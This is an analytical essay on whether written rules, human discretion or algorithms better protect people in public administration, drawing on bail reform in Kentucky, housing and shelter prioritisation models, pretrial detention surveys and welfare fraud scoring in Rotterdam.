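Defenders of bureaucracy think written rules protect people from the officials who handle their cases, because decisions made by rule are easier to check. A bank examiner can ask how a lending model treated each group of applicants and what the bank did about the result, while a caseworker who turns someone down on a hunch leaves much less to examine.

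Suppose a city pays a rent supplement to tenants whose income was no more than €1,500 in each of the past three months. A cleaner who earns €900 a month applies in April. Her employer paid her nothing in January or February, then paid all three months' wages, €2,700, in March. She is poor enough to need the supplement, but she doesn't qualify because her March income was over the limit.

### The case for written rules

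Even this flawed rule gives the cleaner some protection. The city has published it, so anyone can see that a caseworker who waives it for a cousin is breaking it. The cleaner can compare her refusal with a neighbour's. She can also appeal on specific grounds, such as that the office misread her payslips or that the limit was never meant to catch late wages. If the caseworker had found her "unsuitable" instead, she would have little to argue against.

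Without fixed rules, bail decisions can become arbitrary. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal appeals court agreed with a lower court that the cash bail system in Harris County, Texas, violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. The county had a "flawed procedural framework", and individual judges' bail decisions were arbitrary in practice.

The British sociologist Paul du Gay defended officials on moral grounds in his book *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000). Some philosophers had accused them of following rules instead of their consciences, and management reformers wanted them to act more like entrepreneurs. Du Gay replied that impartiality is a demanding ethic of its own. For example, a caseworker deciding a cleaner's case has to set aside any feelings about the cleaner's religion, whether the caseworker dislikes that religion or shares it.

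In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that a democracy's chain of command should connect each caseworker to elected politicians, so that the public can trace who is answerable for a decision. Officials accept limits on their judgment, and in return they carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules. Citing du Gay, Schmitz and Bryson also suggest that even a bureaucracy's slowness can be partly desirable, because it steadies the state when a government changes course too sharply.

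This defence works better against favouritism than against a bad rule. If the limit is wrong, an impartial caseworker will still refuse the cleaner, just as she would refuse a millionaire. Protecting caseworkers from blame when they follow the rule may make this worse, because one who notices the mistake is safe if she applies the limit but takes a personal risk if she doesn't.

### Rules that investigators can test

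Rules written into software may also protect people by making discrimination easier to detect. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that the law forbids discrimination, but courts often cannot tell whether it has happened because human decisions are so ambiguous. A caseworker may not know all her own reasons for doubting an applicant. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about the applicant, run it again and see whether the answer changes, even if nobody can follow the calculation inside. The paper adds that designing an algorithm forces people to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between values that an office might otherwise leave vague.

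"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, but that such benefits "do not happen automatically" and depend on suitable legal requirements. An investigator would need the model, the data behind it, its output in each case and the official's final decision. The reporters who tested Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, depended on the city's cooperation for access.

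Records of decisions can also omit how much discretion staff used. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe research on Dutch subsidies in which the software that recorded social workers' decisions had this gap. An auditor with only those records might find a disparity but be unable to tell whether the rules or the staff had caused it.

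### What officials do with unforeseen cases

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of why rules are never enough. In a 1969 working paper and a later book, he argued that police officers, teachers and caseworkers, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, make policy through their everyday decisions. If officers never ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the posted one. After eight months of fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, Zacka (2018) found that frontline staff have considerable discretion because their instructions are often vague or conflicting.

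Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, extend Lipsky's idea to software that makes decisions about people. They think the main difference between officials and algorithms is when each can reconsider a rule. After mothers protested in 2008, Facebook began allowing photographs of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to work out whether a picture counted if the baby wasn't feeding, or if the child was much older. The moderators could ask what the exception was for and adjust it before deciding. A trained classifier applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with great confidence, and its designers can correct it only after it has taken the photograph down. A caseworker could notice, before refusing the cleaner, that €2,700 is exactly three months' pay.

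People can lose this ability too. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who wanted to remove a photograph of a black child in a white family because the caption implied that the child was the family's pet. She could not persuade her manager, since no rule covered an insult that depended on both the picture and the caption.

Alkhatib and Bernstein's contrast fits the classifiers of 2019 better than it fits current language models. A language model can read a policy alongside an unusual case, reason about the policy's purpose and refer the case to an official before anything happens. But its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and an office still has to decide which cases the model may settle alone.

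Alkhatib and Bernstein also accept that discretion can carry prejudice. If a teacher waives a course requirement for any student who asks, the policy can favour men without anyone intending it, because women are less likely to ask for exceptions.

Stricter rules may not remove discretion. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a state-owned industrial monopoly, where rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them a lot of power over everyone else. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that human judgment is likewise concentrated wherever an algorithm cannot finish the job by itself.

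Software in Los Angeles automatically ranked homeless people for housing according to their answers to a survey. But agencies differed over how to record the answers, and staff judged applicants partly by their attitude. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of one agency, also found that decisions about families were still inconsistent, even though caseworkers gathered the information the algorithms needed and did extra work to make up for the algorithms' faults.

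Pääkkönen and colleagues conclude that designers should deliberately leave room for discretion so that a system can handle cases nobody foresaw. The Los Angeles example is a reason to choose carefully where to leave it. A homeless applicant who challenged the ranking formula might have been challenging the wrong step, because the harm could have occurred when someone typed in her answers. Pääkkönen and colleagues tentatively suggest recording who entered each answer so that an auditor could look for systematic differences between staff.

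### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky's 2011 bail reform is a good case for comparing rules with discretion, because legislators told judges what to do with a risk score but let them depart from the advice. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), officials asked 12 yes-or-no questions about each defendant and added up points, to a maximum of 24. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no settled local address added two. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw only the risk level.

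*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* describes a state law from June 2011 that recommended release without money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could refuse but had to give a reason. In the months before the law, about 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 per cent of those defendants without requiring money.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used about 142,000 cases to estimate the recommendation's effect. It compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, to cancel out anything that affected all bail decisions. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for black defendants.

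| Difference between white and black defendants in release without money bail | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| If judges had always followed the recommendation | 3.3 |
| In practice, after the reform | 9.3 |

The 3.3 points came from the score, which rated more black defendants as high risk. The rest of the difference arose because judges departed from the recommendation more often for black defendants. Most of this was due to differences between judges, as earlier research on Kentucky had also found. Judges' response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller when the share of black defendants in their courts was 10 points higher. This link was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so the racial make-up of a judge's caseload may not be the cause.

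Her preferred explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from political blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and voters notice when a released defendant commits a crime but never learn which jailed defendants would have behaved well. After 2011, a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off, even though judges could already see their risk levels before the reform. The protection from blame that Schmitz and Bryson describe can make officials more lenient when the rule recommends leniency. Judges in racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation protected them less.

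Kentucky's reform is qualified evidence that discretion can harm people. Black defendants were better off after the reform, though they gained less than white defendants. Judges had treated black and white defendants with low or moderate scores much alike when there was no recommendation. The disparity appeared when legislators introduced a lenient rule that judges could ignore. A binding rule would have left a smaller gap and spared most defendants of either race from money bail. But it would also have prevented a judge from acting on a specific threat that the 12 questions missed, and the figures in the table don't show how many more people would have missed court or committed crimes.

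Requiring judges to give a reason did not restrain them much. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) adds that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that the early gains faded.

Judges sometimes have good reasons to override risk scores. Narayanan cites research in which judges departed from the scores because they considered young defendants less to blame for their actions, a factor the scores left out. In another study, about 10 per cent of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used information it lacked. That is a good reason to find out what those judges know, but a weak argument for trusting every judge's overrides.

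The scores also made it possible to find the disparity. Albright could compare black and white defendants with identical totals because Kentucky had recorded both the answers and the judges' decisions, and officials shared the data with her. Without a common score, a judge could have said that the defendants were different. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues predicted something close to this, except that here the algorithm helped to expose unequal treatment by people.

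### One claim under three arrangements

If the city applies its rent supplement rule without exceptions, it will refuse the cleaner and everyone else in her position. Suppose 1,000 tenants apply, of whom 600 meet the rule and another 40 deserve the supplement but fail the rule because they received several months' wages at once. The city wrongly refuses all 40. But the mistake is consistent, so a tenants' group could read the rule and work out who had lost money and why.

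Now suppose the city drops the limit and tells caseworkers to help whoever needs it. A sympathetic caseworker will accept the cleaner's explanation, while a suspicious one may think she is hiding income. If half of the 40 succeed, 20 are still refused. But caseworkers can now refuse people who would have met the old rule. If they do so in only 3 per cent of those 600 cases, another 18 tenants lose the supplement. That makes 38 wrongful refusals, compared with 40 under the old rule, and they are much harder to find.

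The city could instead keep the rule but let caseworkers depart from it if they record why. A caseworker might write that the March payment covered three months and attach a letter from the employer. A caseworker who refused would have to name the limit she had applied and tell the cleaner how to appeal to someone who had not handled the claim, and the cleaner could bring the letter to the appeal herself.

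If caseworkers made no exceptions and 10 of the 40 appealed and won, the other 30 would still get nothing. They would benefit only if somebody noticed the recurring problem and changed the rule. Averaging income over three months would put the cleaner's income at €900 and settle her claim without discretion. The city could reopen the earlier refusals on the same basis.

A fixed rule therefore protects people better once an office understands a recurring problem and can check for it with ordinary documents. Discretion is more valuable when a case is new. For example, a tenant's wages might go into an account that only her violent partner can use, a situation that the people who wrote the rule may never have considered. If caseworkers record the exceptions they make, the office can use what they learn to improve the rule, but Kentucky's experience suggests that somebody has to read and compare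 the reasons. Otherwise, an office could accept letters about late wages from some tenants and reject them from others for years.

### Values, policies and individual decisions

Narayanan wants researchers to study this whole arrangement of people, rules and software, which he calls an "algorithmic bureaucracy". He compares how older and newer kinds work at three levels:

| Level | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
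|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Mixed up with policymaking and seldom explicit | Designers must make them explicit |
| Policies | Officials give priority to categories of people | Trained models, rules in software, or both |
| Individual decisions | Frontline officials | People and software together |

Narayanan thinks a common picture of government is wrong about almost everything. In that picture, politicians set the goals, experts find the best policy and frontline staff carry it out, which would mean software could take over the last two jobs. For the top level, he relies on a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'".

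Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank their values first and choose policies afterwards. How much someone cares about speed compared with accuracy depends on how much of each is on offer. Suppose the rent office can pay claims in five weeks with 2 per cent of them wrong, or in two weeks with 6 per cent wrong. An official who picks the slower system learns that she would not accept four more mistakes per hundred claims to save three weeks. She might choose differently if the slower system took six months. Lindblom thought people discover such preferences only by comparing specific policies. He also thought that in practice officials judge a policy good when they can agree on it, even if they disagree about why.

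A survey described by Narayanan gives some support to this method. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them. A court would probably have learned much less about where to set its cut-off from a direct question about the value of liberty.

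Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang (2022) studied how American social programmes decide whom to help, and called the usual method "categorical prioritisation". Officials sort people into categories by characteristics they consider important, then rank the categories. A housing office might put homeless families at the top of its waiting list, then disabled tenants, then everyone else by date of application. Narayanan sees this as an example of muddling through, because officials settle what they value as they argue over the categories. Applicants can also easily understand the order, though it treats everyone within a category alike.

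Designers normally have to state a goal before they train a model, without knowing what policy will result. Narayanan warns that whoever is most persistent may then choose the goal, or engineers may pick whatever is easiest to compute. He argues that the move to algorithms in organ transplants has favoured maximising the benefit from each organ over other ideas of who deserves one, with little public debate.

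He suggests letting people revise the goals while the model is being built. Analysts could show what several candidate models would do, and officials and the public could change the goals after seeing the results. An office could also combine categories with scores. The rent office, for example, might put everyone facing eviction first and use a model only to rank the claims within that group.

This is a sensible response to Lindblom, but Narayanan's proposal has to avoid a weakness in Lindblom's account. Officials may agree on a policy because they share the same blind spots, and the cleaner had no part in their discussions. An explicit goal gives her and other outsiders something to object to, which is why Narayanan wants goals that the public can understand as well as ones the negotiators can accept.

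### What appeals cost

Narayanan thinks that many algorithmic scandals had less to do with bias than with a lack of explanations and appeals. Governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on faulty data, without giving them a way to reply. He finds that organisations have been more willing to correct a statistical disparity than to offer a real appeal. Appeals need staff, and cutting staff was often the reason for buying the software. Vendors promise full automation, then point to small print about human review when mistakes emerge.

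Narayanan therefore wants researchers to measure the cost of human involvement, which they seldom do. Suppose the rent office decides 10,000 claims a year, and a more complicated model would raise its accuracy from 94 to 95 per cent, preventing 100 mistakes. If people found the new decisions harder to understand and lodged 600 appeals instead of 300, at €400 each, the office would spend another €120,000, or €1,200 for each mistake prevented. It might do better to keep the simpler model and spend the money on supplements. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo which found that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than identifying the neediest more accurately.

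Such calculations can mislead, as Narayanan admits, because the price of an appeal is easier to measure than the value of getting one. The budget includes the caseworker's time but not the cleaner's unpaid rent. A low number of appeals may also mean that people did not know they could appeal or were put off by the forms.

Software might make some appeals cheaper. Narayanan imagines a system that explains its decision, accepts documents showing that a record is wrong, and passes unfamiliar cases to an official. In August 2025 he thought this was not close, but language models have improved quickly since then and can easily read an employer's letter. If the office had recorded the wrong wage, such a system could correct it in minutes. But the cleaner's record is accurate, and she is objecting to the three-month limit. She needs to reach someone with the authority to make an exception or change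 the rule.

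## Can formal models expose the faults of the systems they describe?

A tenants' group that wanted the city to change its three-month income limit could build a formal model by writing the published rule as a short program. It could then run the program on real payslips and count the poor households that fail because an employer paid late. The count would use the city's own categories and arithmetic, and it would be evidence against the rule.

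Abebe, Barocas and colleagues defend this kind of work in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019). They accept much of the criticism of fairness research. For example, they worry that equalising college offers across groups could substitute for the harder job of improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. But they argue that computing can also help people who want deeper change.

### What computing can contribute

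Abebe and colleagues suggest treating formal definitions of fairness mainly as diagnostic tools. They value diagnostic studies that measure a problem precisely without claiming that software will solve it, such as one by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records.

Designing an algorithm also forces people to be specific about their aims, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a city can afford one housing subsidy, which would cut either a pensioner's risk of eviction from 90 to 85 per cent or a young couple's from 40 to 10 per cent. An official who wants as few evictions as possible should help the couple, while one who wants to protect whoever is in most danger should help the pensioner. Abebe and colleagues cite a proof that switching between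 two such aims can exactly reverse the order in which a city should help households.

Specifying what a model predicts can also reveal that it predicts the wrong thing. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or violently hurt someone. Some risk tools instead predict whether the defendant will miss any court date, which they may do only because they have no transport or mix up the time.

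Researchers can also use mathematics to rebut claims about what technology can do. The impossibility theorems rule out a whole class of remedies, whereas a vendor can answer criticism of one product by promising a better one. In a less mathematical case, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use software to assess whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". Computing scholars said in a letter to the agency that no method could do this reliably. The agency later abandoned the plan, though Abebe and colleagues do not show that the letter was the reason.

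Finally, a story about software can draw attention to an old injustice. Abebe and colleagues call this "synecdoche", the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about American poverty policy, but it probably reached more readers because it was also about algorithms. However, readers may blame only the software. When reporters revealed that Finnish prisoners were labelling data for a technology company, some critics replied that exploiting prison labour was much older than AI.

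Abebe and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases show that such work can help but not how often it does.

### Analysing an office or running one

The same formula can help outsiders judge an institution, as it did in ProPublica's study of COMPAS, or help officials run one, as it did in Amsterdam. ProPublica's readers could conclude that courts should stop using the scores. Amsterdam had already decided what Smart Check was for, so officials at first used the measure only to decide whether to adjust the system.

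Narayanan and his textbook co-authors accept fairness measures as diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination somewhere in the decision-making system, but they say designers should never treat the measures as constraints to satisfy. This may be too strict, because a lender that searches for a model with a smaller disparity is partly treating a fairness measure as a target, and the search could get more people loans.

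Analysts can also ask questions that an office has little reason to ask. The lending model, for example, showed how demographic parity could lower borrowers' credit scores, but it did not help any bank choose its customers. A model is especially useful for criticism when analysts use it to vary something the institution treats as fixed, such as the number of people it will help.

### Rationing by rank

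Shelters, hospitals and schools often sort people by need and serve the neediest first. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine what this does to different social groups when there is too little to go round. In their model, an office serves ranked categories in order until it reaches one that it can only partly serve. Everyone in this cut-off category has the same chance of a place:

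chance = places left / people in the category

People in lower categories get nothing. A group's receipt rate is the share of its members, across all categories, that the office can expect to serve. The invented office below has 60 applicants from two groups.

| Category | People | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neediest) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 40 |

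With 20 places, the office serves everyone in category 1 and has ten places left for the 20 people in category 2, who each have a 50 per cent chance of getting one. It can expect to serve 8 + 3 = 11 members of group X and 2 + 7 = 9 members of group Y. With only five places, people in category 1 each have a 50 per cent chance and nobody else has a chance. The office can then expect to serve four members of group X and one of group Y.

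| | 20 places | 5 places |
|---|---|---|
| Share of X served | 55% | 20% |
| Share of Y served | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Absolute gap | 32.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Ratio of X to Y | 2.4 | 8 |

The cut almost halves the gap but more than triples the ratio, although the office treats everyone in the same category alike. The disparity comes from the make-up of the categories. Category 1 contains 40 per cent of group X but 5 per cent of group Y, so when the office serves only that category, members of X are eight times as likely as members of Y to get a place.

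Moon and Guha prove more generally that, as an office adds places, the absolute gap changes at a steady rate within each category, but the ratio can change sharply when one group's receipt rate is close to zero. Suppose category 1 held ten members of X and none of Y, and category 2 held four of X and 16 of Y, with the group totals unchanged. With 11 places, the office would serve 51 per cent of X and 2 per cent of Y, a ratio of 25.5. With 12 places, the ratio would fall to 13.

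They conclude that relative disparities can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink, but this depends on the mix of people. In the original example, the ratio stays at 8 for any number of places from one to ten, because both groups' rates fall in proportion.

An office could instead reserve a fixed share of its places for each category. If it gave half to category 1, 30 per cent to category 2 and the rest to category 3, the ratio would be about 2.3 whether it had 20 places or five. But with five places, it would serve only 2.5 of the ten neediest people on average, whereas strict ranking would serve five.

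Moon and Guha illustrate the choice with Toronto's shelter counts from October 2024. If the city could house only 5 per cent of the people in shelters and put families before single adults, it would house 5.5 per cent of refugee claimants and 4.4 per cent of everyone else. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugee claimants would be 26 per cent more likely to get a home. Reserving 70 per cent of the homes for families and 30 per cent for single adults would reduce the 26 per cent to 13 per cent.

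They suggest that the small gap may reassure officials while applicants experience the ratio. This is plausible, but they did not ask any applicants. The ratio also depends on which outcome an analyst counts. In the invented office, cutting the places from 20 to five makes the refusal rates more alike, because nearly everyone is now refused. Members of Y were 1.7 times as likely as members of X to be refused before the cut, and only 1.2 times as likely after it.

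The model covers one round of allocation and assumes equal chances within each category. Real offices run several rounds, and their staff use discretion, which could widen or narrow the disparities. Moon and Guha object to politicians who treat efficient ranking as a reason to provide less. They do not want to abolish ranking, which may be the only acceptable choice when some people's needs are urgent.

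### Is anyone dangerous enough to jail?

American courts allow judges to detain a defendant before trial if the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but they do not say how to compare the two. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, applied this test literally in the survey that Narayanan describes. They asked people to choose between jail and being the victim of a crime. This avoided putting a price on either harm, which would have been misleading because a dollar means more to a poor person.

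The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson add that nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been incarcerated. These respondents gave almost the same median answers as everyone else.

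If detention has to prevent at least as much harm as it causes, it must meet this condition:

probability of the crime × harm of the crime ≥ harm of the detention

The median view is that a month in jail does as much harm as a serious assault. On that view, a judge could justify detaining someone for a month to prevent an assault only if the assault were otherwise certain, and for two weeks only if its probability were at least about 50 per cent. But in a validation study of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had only a 2.5 per cent chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, and jailing them would do about 40 times as much harm as an assault.

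Arrests undercount crimes, so this comparison is too favourable to the defendants. If police make an arrest for only 46 per cent of violent crimes, as in the FBI figures cited in the COMPAS dispute, the true rate would be about 5.4 per cent. The detentions would still do about 18 times as much harm as they prevented. But a murder is far worse than an assault, so a credible threat to kill someone could justify detention at a much lower probability. Stevenson and Mayson also left out flight risk, public spending and fear in the community.

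Stevenson and Mayson's result would count against jailing people for their scores even if COMPAS's mistakes fell equally on black and white defendants. The scores helped them make this argument by letting them compare a probability of 2.5 per cent with the harm of jail. They could not have calculated anything from a judge's unexplained view that a defendant was "dangerous".

### More places or better predictions?

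More than half of American public schools use software to predict which pupils may drop out, so they can direct help to those pupils. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2023) asks when a school system would do more good by hiring extra counsellors than by improving the predictions. He compares the two with a "prediction-access ratio", the gain from helping more people divided by the gain from predicting better.

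In his simplest model, the benefit of help varies from person to person along a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The programme can help a share *α* of the population and picks the people with the highest predicted benefit. The predictor explains a fraction *γ*² of the variation in benefit. The average gain across the whole population is

*V* = *αμ* + *γσφ*(*z*)

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that a share *α* of people exceed, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve there. A programme that picked people at random would gain *αμ*. The rest is what prediction adds.

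In a hypothetical school system with 10,000 pupils and 200 tutoring places, *α* = 0.02. Tutoring raises a pupil's test score by one point on average, with a standard deviation of ten points, and the predictor explains 9 per cent of that variation (*γ* = 0.3). Adding 100 places would raise the pupils' combined scores by about 689 points, while raising *γ* to 0.31 would add only about 48. The prediction-access ratio is therefore about 14, close to Perdomo's rule of thumb for scarce resources, *γ*/*α* = 15. The school system should buy the extra places unless they cost more than 14 times as much as the better predictor.

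This comparison can overstate the advantage of adding places, because 100 more would be a 50 per cent expansion, while the change in *γ* is small. To get the same benefit from better prediction alone, the school system would need a predictor that explained about 20 per cent of the variation instead of 9. That might require intrusive new data about pupils' families, which Perdomo says planners should count as a drawback.

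Perdomo finds that widening access usually has an even greater advantage when the outcome is yes or no, such as graduating on time. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need. In these programmes, small improvements in prediction matter most when a predictor explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it. Most current systems explain about 20 per cent, and at that level widening access still does more than improving prediction.

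Perdomo's results apply only to help that benefits most of the people who might receive it, so they don't support investigating more welfare applicants or jailing more defendants. He also assumes that planners know the costs and can predict who will benefit from help, which is harder than predicting who will struggle without it. But his model treats the number of places as a choice. Planners could use a fairness criterion to check how the same 200 places were shared between groups without asking why there were only 200.

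### Four conditions for a useful model

A model built to criticize a system can mislead people as easily as an official one. Fish and Stark propose four conditions to guide building values into a model, and each can be used to question the invented office with 60 applicants.

Value fidelity requires the mathematics to fit the value as people understand it in a particular setting. In a shelter, serving the neediest first may reflect a duty to keep people from freezing, but the same ranking may not suit school places. The ratio between groups X and Y also has to fit the setting. If members of X are in more danger, the office may have good reason to serve more of them, and equal receipt rates could be unfair.

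Appropriate accuracy applies to what the variables mean as well as to the predictions. Category 1 is supposed to contain the neediest people, but it may instead contain those who described their problems most fully on a form. The assumption that everyone in the cut-off category has an equal chance could also be wrong. If staff telephone people and give each place to whoever answers, applicants without phones will do worse. Fish and Stark generally prefer a simple model that people can understand to a complicated one that tries to include everything.

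Value legibility means that a model should show anything morally important, or that the modellers should deal with it some other way. This model shows the number of places, so anyone can work out what ten more would do. But it does not distinguish between a refused applicant who can stay with her sister and one who will sleep outside.

Value contestation requires modellers to recognise that they are taking sides in disputes about values, and to let other people challenge their choices. Somebody chose how to order the categories, how to define the groups and whether to report the gap or the ratio. Applicants might object to any of these choices, or to the number of places.

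Fish and Stark also want modellers to ask at the start whether they should build a model at all. They concede that designers should consider the consequences of something before building it, but often cannot know them until they have built it. They advise stopping if the goal plainly conflicts with the available means. They call for pilot projects to test the method, so there is little evidence yet that it would stop modellers from building a bad model.

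### Can an office adopt the criticism?

Even a model that meets these conditions may end up helping the institution whose faults it was meant to expose. The 80% rule began as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. Abebe and colleagues report that some practitioners now treat it as a target, enforcing it strictly and sometimes neglecting other kinds of bias. They relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it.

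An office could do the same with Moon and Guha's ratio. Suppose a regulator told the invented office, which now has only five places, to keep the ratio between the groups below 2. The office could merge categories 1 and 2. The new top category would contain 14 of the 20 members of X (70 per cent) and 16 of the 40 members of Y (40 per cent), so the ratio would fall from 8 to 1.75. The office would meet the target without adding any places, and the ten neediest people's chance of getting one would fall from a half to a sixth.

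The other models are even easier to adopt because their authors want officials to use them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* shows policymakers how to calculate the prediction-access ratio in their own programmes. Stevenson and Mayson want legislators to specify what probability of what harm, over what period, justifies detention. Courts would need records and validation studies to apply such a formal rule.

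But adopting such a model does not always strengthen an institution. A law based on Stevenson and Mayson's survey would stop judges from jailing most of the defendants they now detain as dangerous, which would reduce their power even though it added procedure. Perdomo's calculation might lead a school system to hire more counsellors, which would enlarge the administration, but many pupils would welcome it.

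Critics who attack a tool only for working badly run a greater risk of prompting improvements to it. Abebe and colleagues cite the surveillance scholar Kevin Haggerty, who noticed that when opponents of CCTV argued that the cameras were ineffective, they gave the authorities a reason to install better ones. Similarly, Microsoft and IBM responded to the finding that face-analysis software was less accurate for dark-skinned women by announcing more accurate products. But further research and campaigning also led several American cities to ban police from using facial recognition. Nabil Hassein had argued in 2017 that making the software equally accurate for black people was a very different aim from restricting police surveillance, and campaigners who wanted a ban needed that argument as well as the error rates.

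A tool for running an office can also supply evidence for challenging the office's limits. According to Abebe and colleagues, the Los Angeles mayor's 2016 homelessness strategy benefited from the city's system for ranking homeless people, and funding for low-income housing and homelessness services then increased. They do not show that the increase depended on the ranking system. Still, a city that ranks everyone who needs a home can count how many it left without one, and campaigners can use that figure if the city publishes it.

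## Can people intervene before a system is formalised?

A city decides to rank people for housing and defines what counts as need before campaigners can count the people the ranking left homeless. Anyone who objects to those decisions needs a way to do so earlier, and researchers have proposed several. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is a good case for comparing these proposals because the city made its most important choices before anyone could have tested the model for bias.

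In 2017 Rotterdam decided to manage its benefits with data and hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a system for finding people who were claiming unlawfully. Accenture trained a model on known fraud cases. From 2018 the city used it to give each welfare recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and investigated roughly the highest-scoring tenth. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the model drew on 315 variables, including recipients' hobbies, their perseverance and how well they coped with setbacks. Some of the variables came from caseworkers' personal impressions.

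Lighthouse Reports tested the model and found that non-Dutch mothers with money troubles were among the highest-risk profiles, especially if they were young and spoke little Dutch. It published these results in March 2023. Van Schie and colleagues date the end of the system to 2021 in one place and 2023 in another, so it is unclear how much the reporting contributed to ending it.

### Four moments of decision

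Projects like this one involve four kinds of decision, which people often go back and revise. The table lists Rotterdam's decisions and a possible alternative to each.

| Moment | What Rotterdam decided | What it might have considered |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the social problem | Some residents claim benefits unlawfully | Some residents cannot follow the rules |
| Deciding whether to predict | Score every recipient | Write clearer letters, or check people at random |
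| Choosing the target and categories | Learn from known fraud cases, using 315 variables | Use only facts that bear on entitlement |
| Designing the model | Investigate about the top tenth of scores | Use another algorithm, cut-off or fairness constraint |

Most fairness methods apply only when someone is designing the model. An analyst could equalise false positive rates between mothers and childless women without asking why the city wanted to score either group. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that most responsible AI toolkits also assume an organisation has already decided to build the system.

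The way universities organise research may help to explain this. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fair AI. Most had collaborated on the same EU-funded project, so they are a narrow sample. They took some interest in social questions, but they had to win grants, find staff, obtain data and publish papers that their discipline would recognise. A researcher can compare two algorithms on a public dataset within those limits, but finding out whether a city should score its welfare recipients would require the city's cooperation and perhaps several years.

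### From "lead quality" to a credit score of 500

Intervening early also requires knowing when the decisions happen. The best evidence comes from Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American company while studying how its staff turned business aims into prediction tasks.

A subsidiary, referred to as CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. After some debate, the staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Dealers had different standards, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

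The data scientists then found that few dealers had told CarCorp whom they approved. The company had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and the staff wondered whether they could predict scores for the rest. But suppliers gave the scores in different ranges. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500.

Business analysts suggested a way around this. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances with dealers, so the team needed only two categories, above 500 and below. But many leads fell in the 476 to 525 range, which included people from both categories. The models did little better than chance, free tax data did not help, and the team decided against buying better data. The company halted the project two months later.

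Suppose a woman has a steady job and a credit score of 480. Under the matching version, CarCorp might have found a dealer who had financed people like her. Under the later version, it would have classed her as a bad lead and perhaps never passed on her name. But matching could also have reproduced dealers' prejudices, and the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is plainly fairer. An auditor comparing error rates at the end would have learned how well the model predicted scores above 500, but not that the company had started with a different question.

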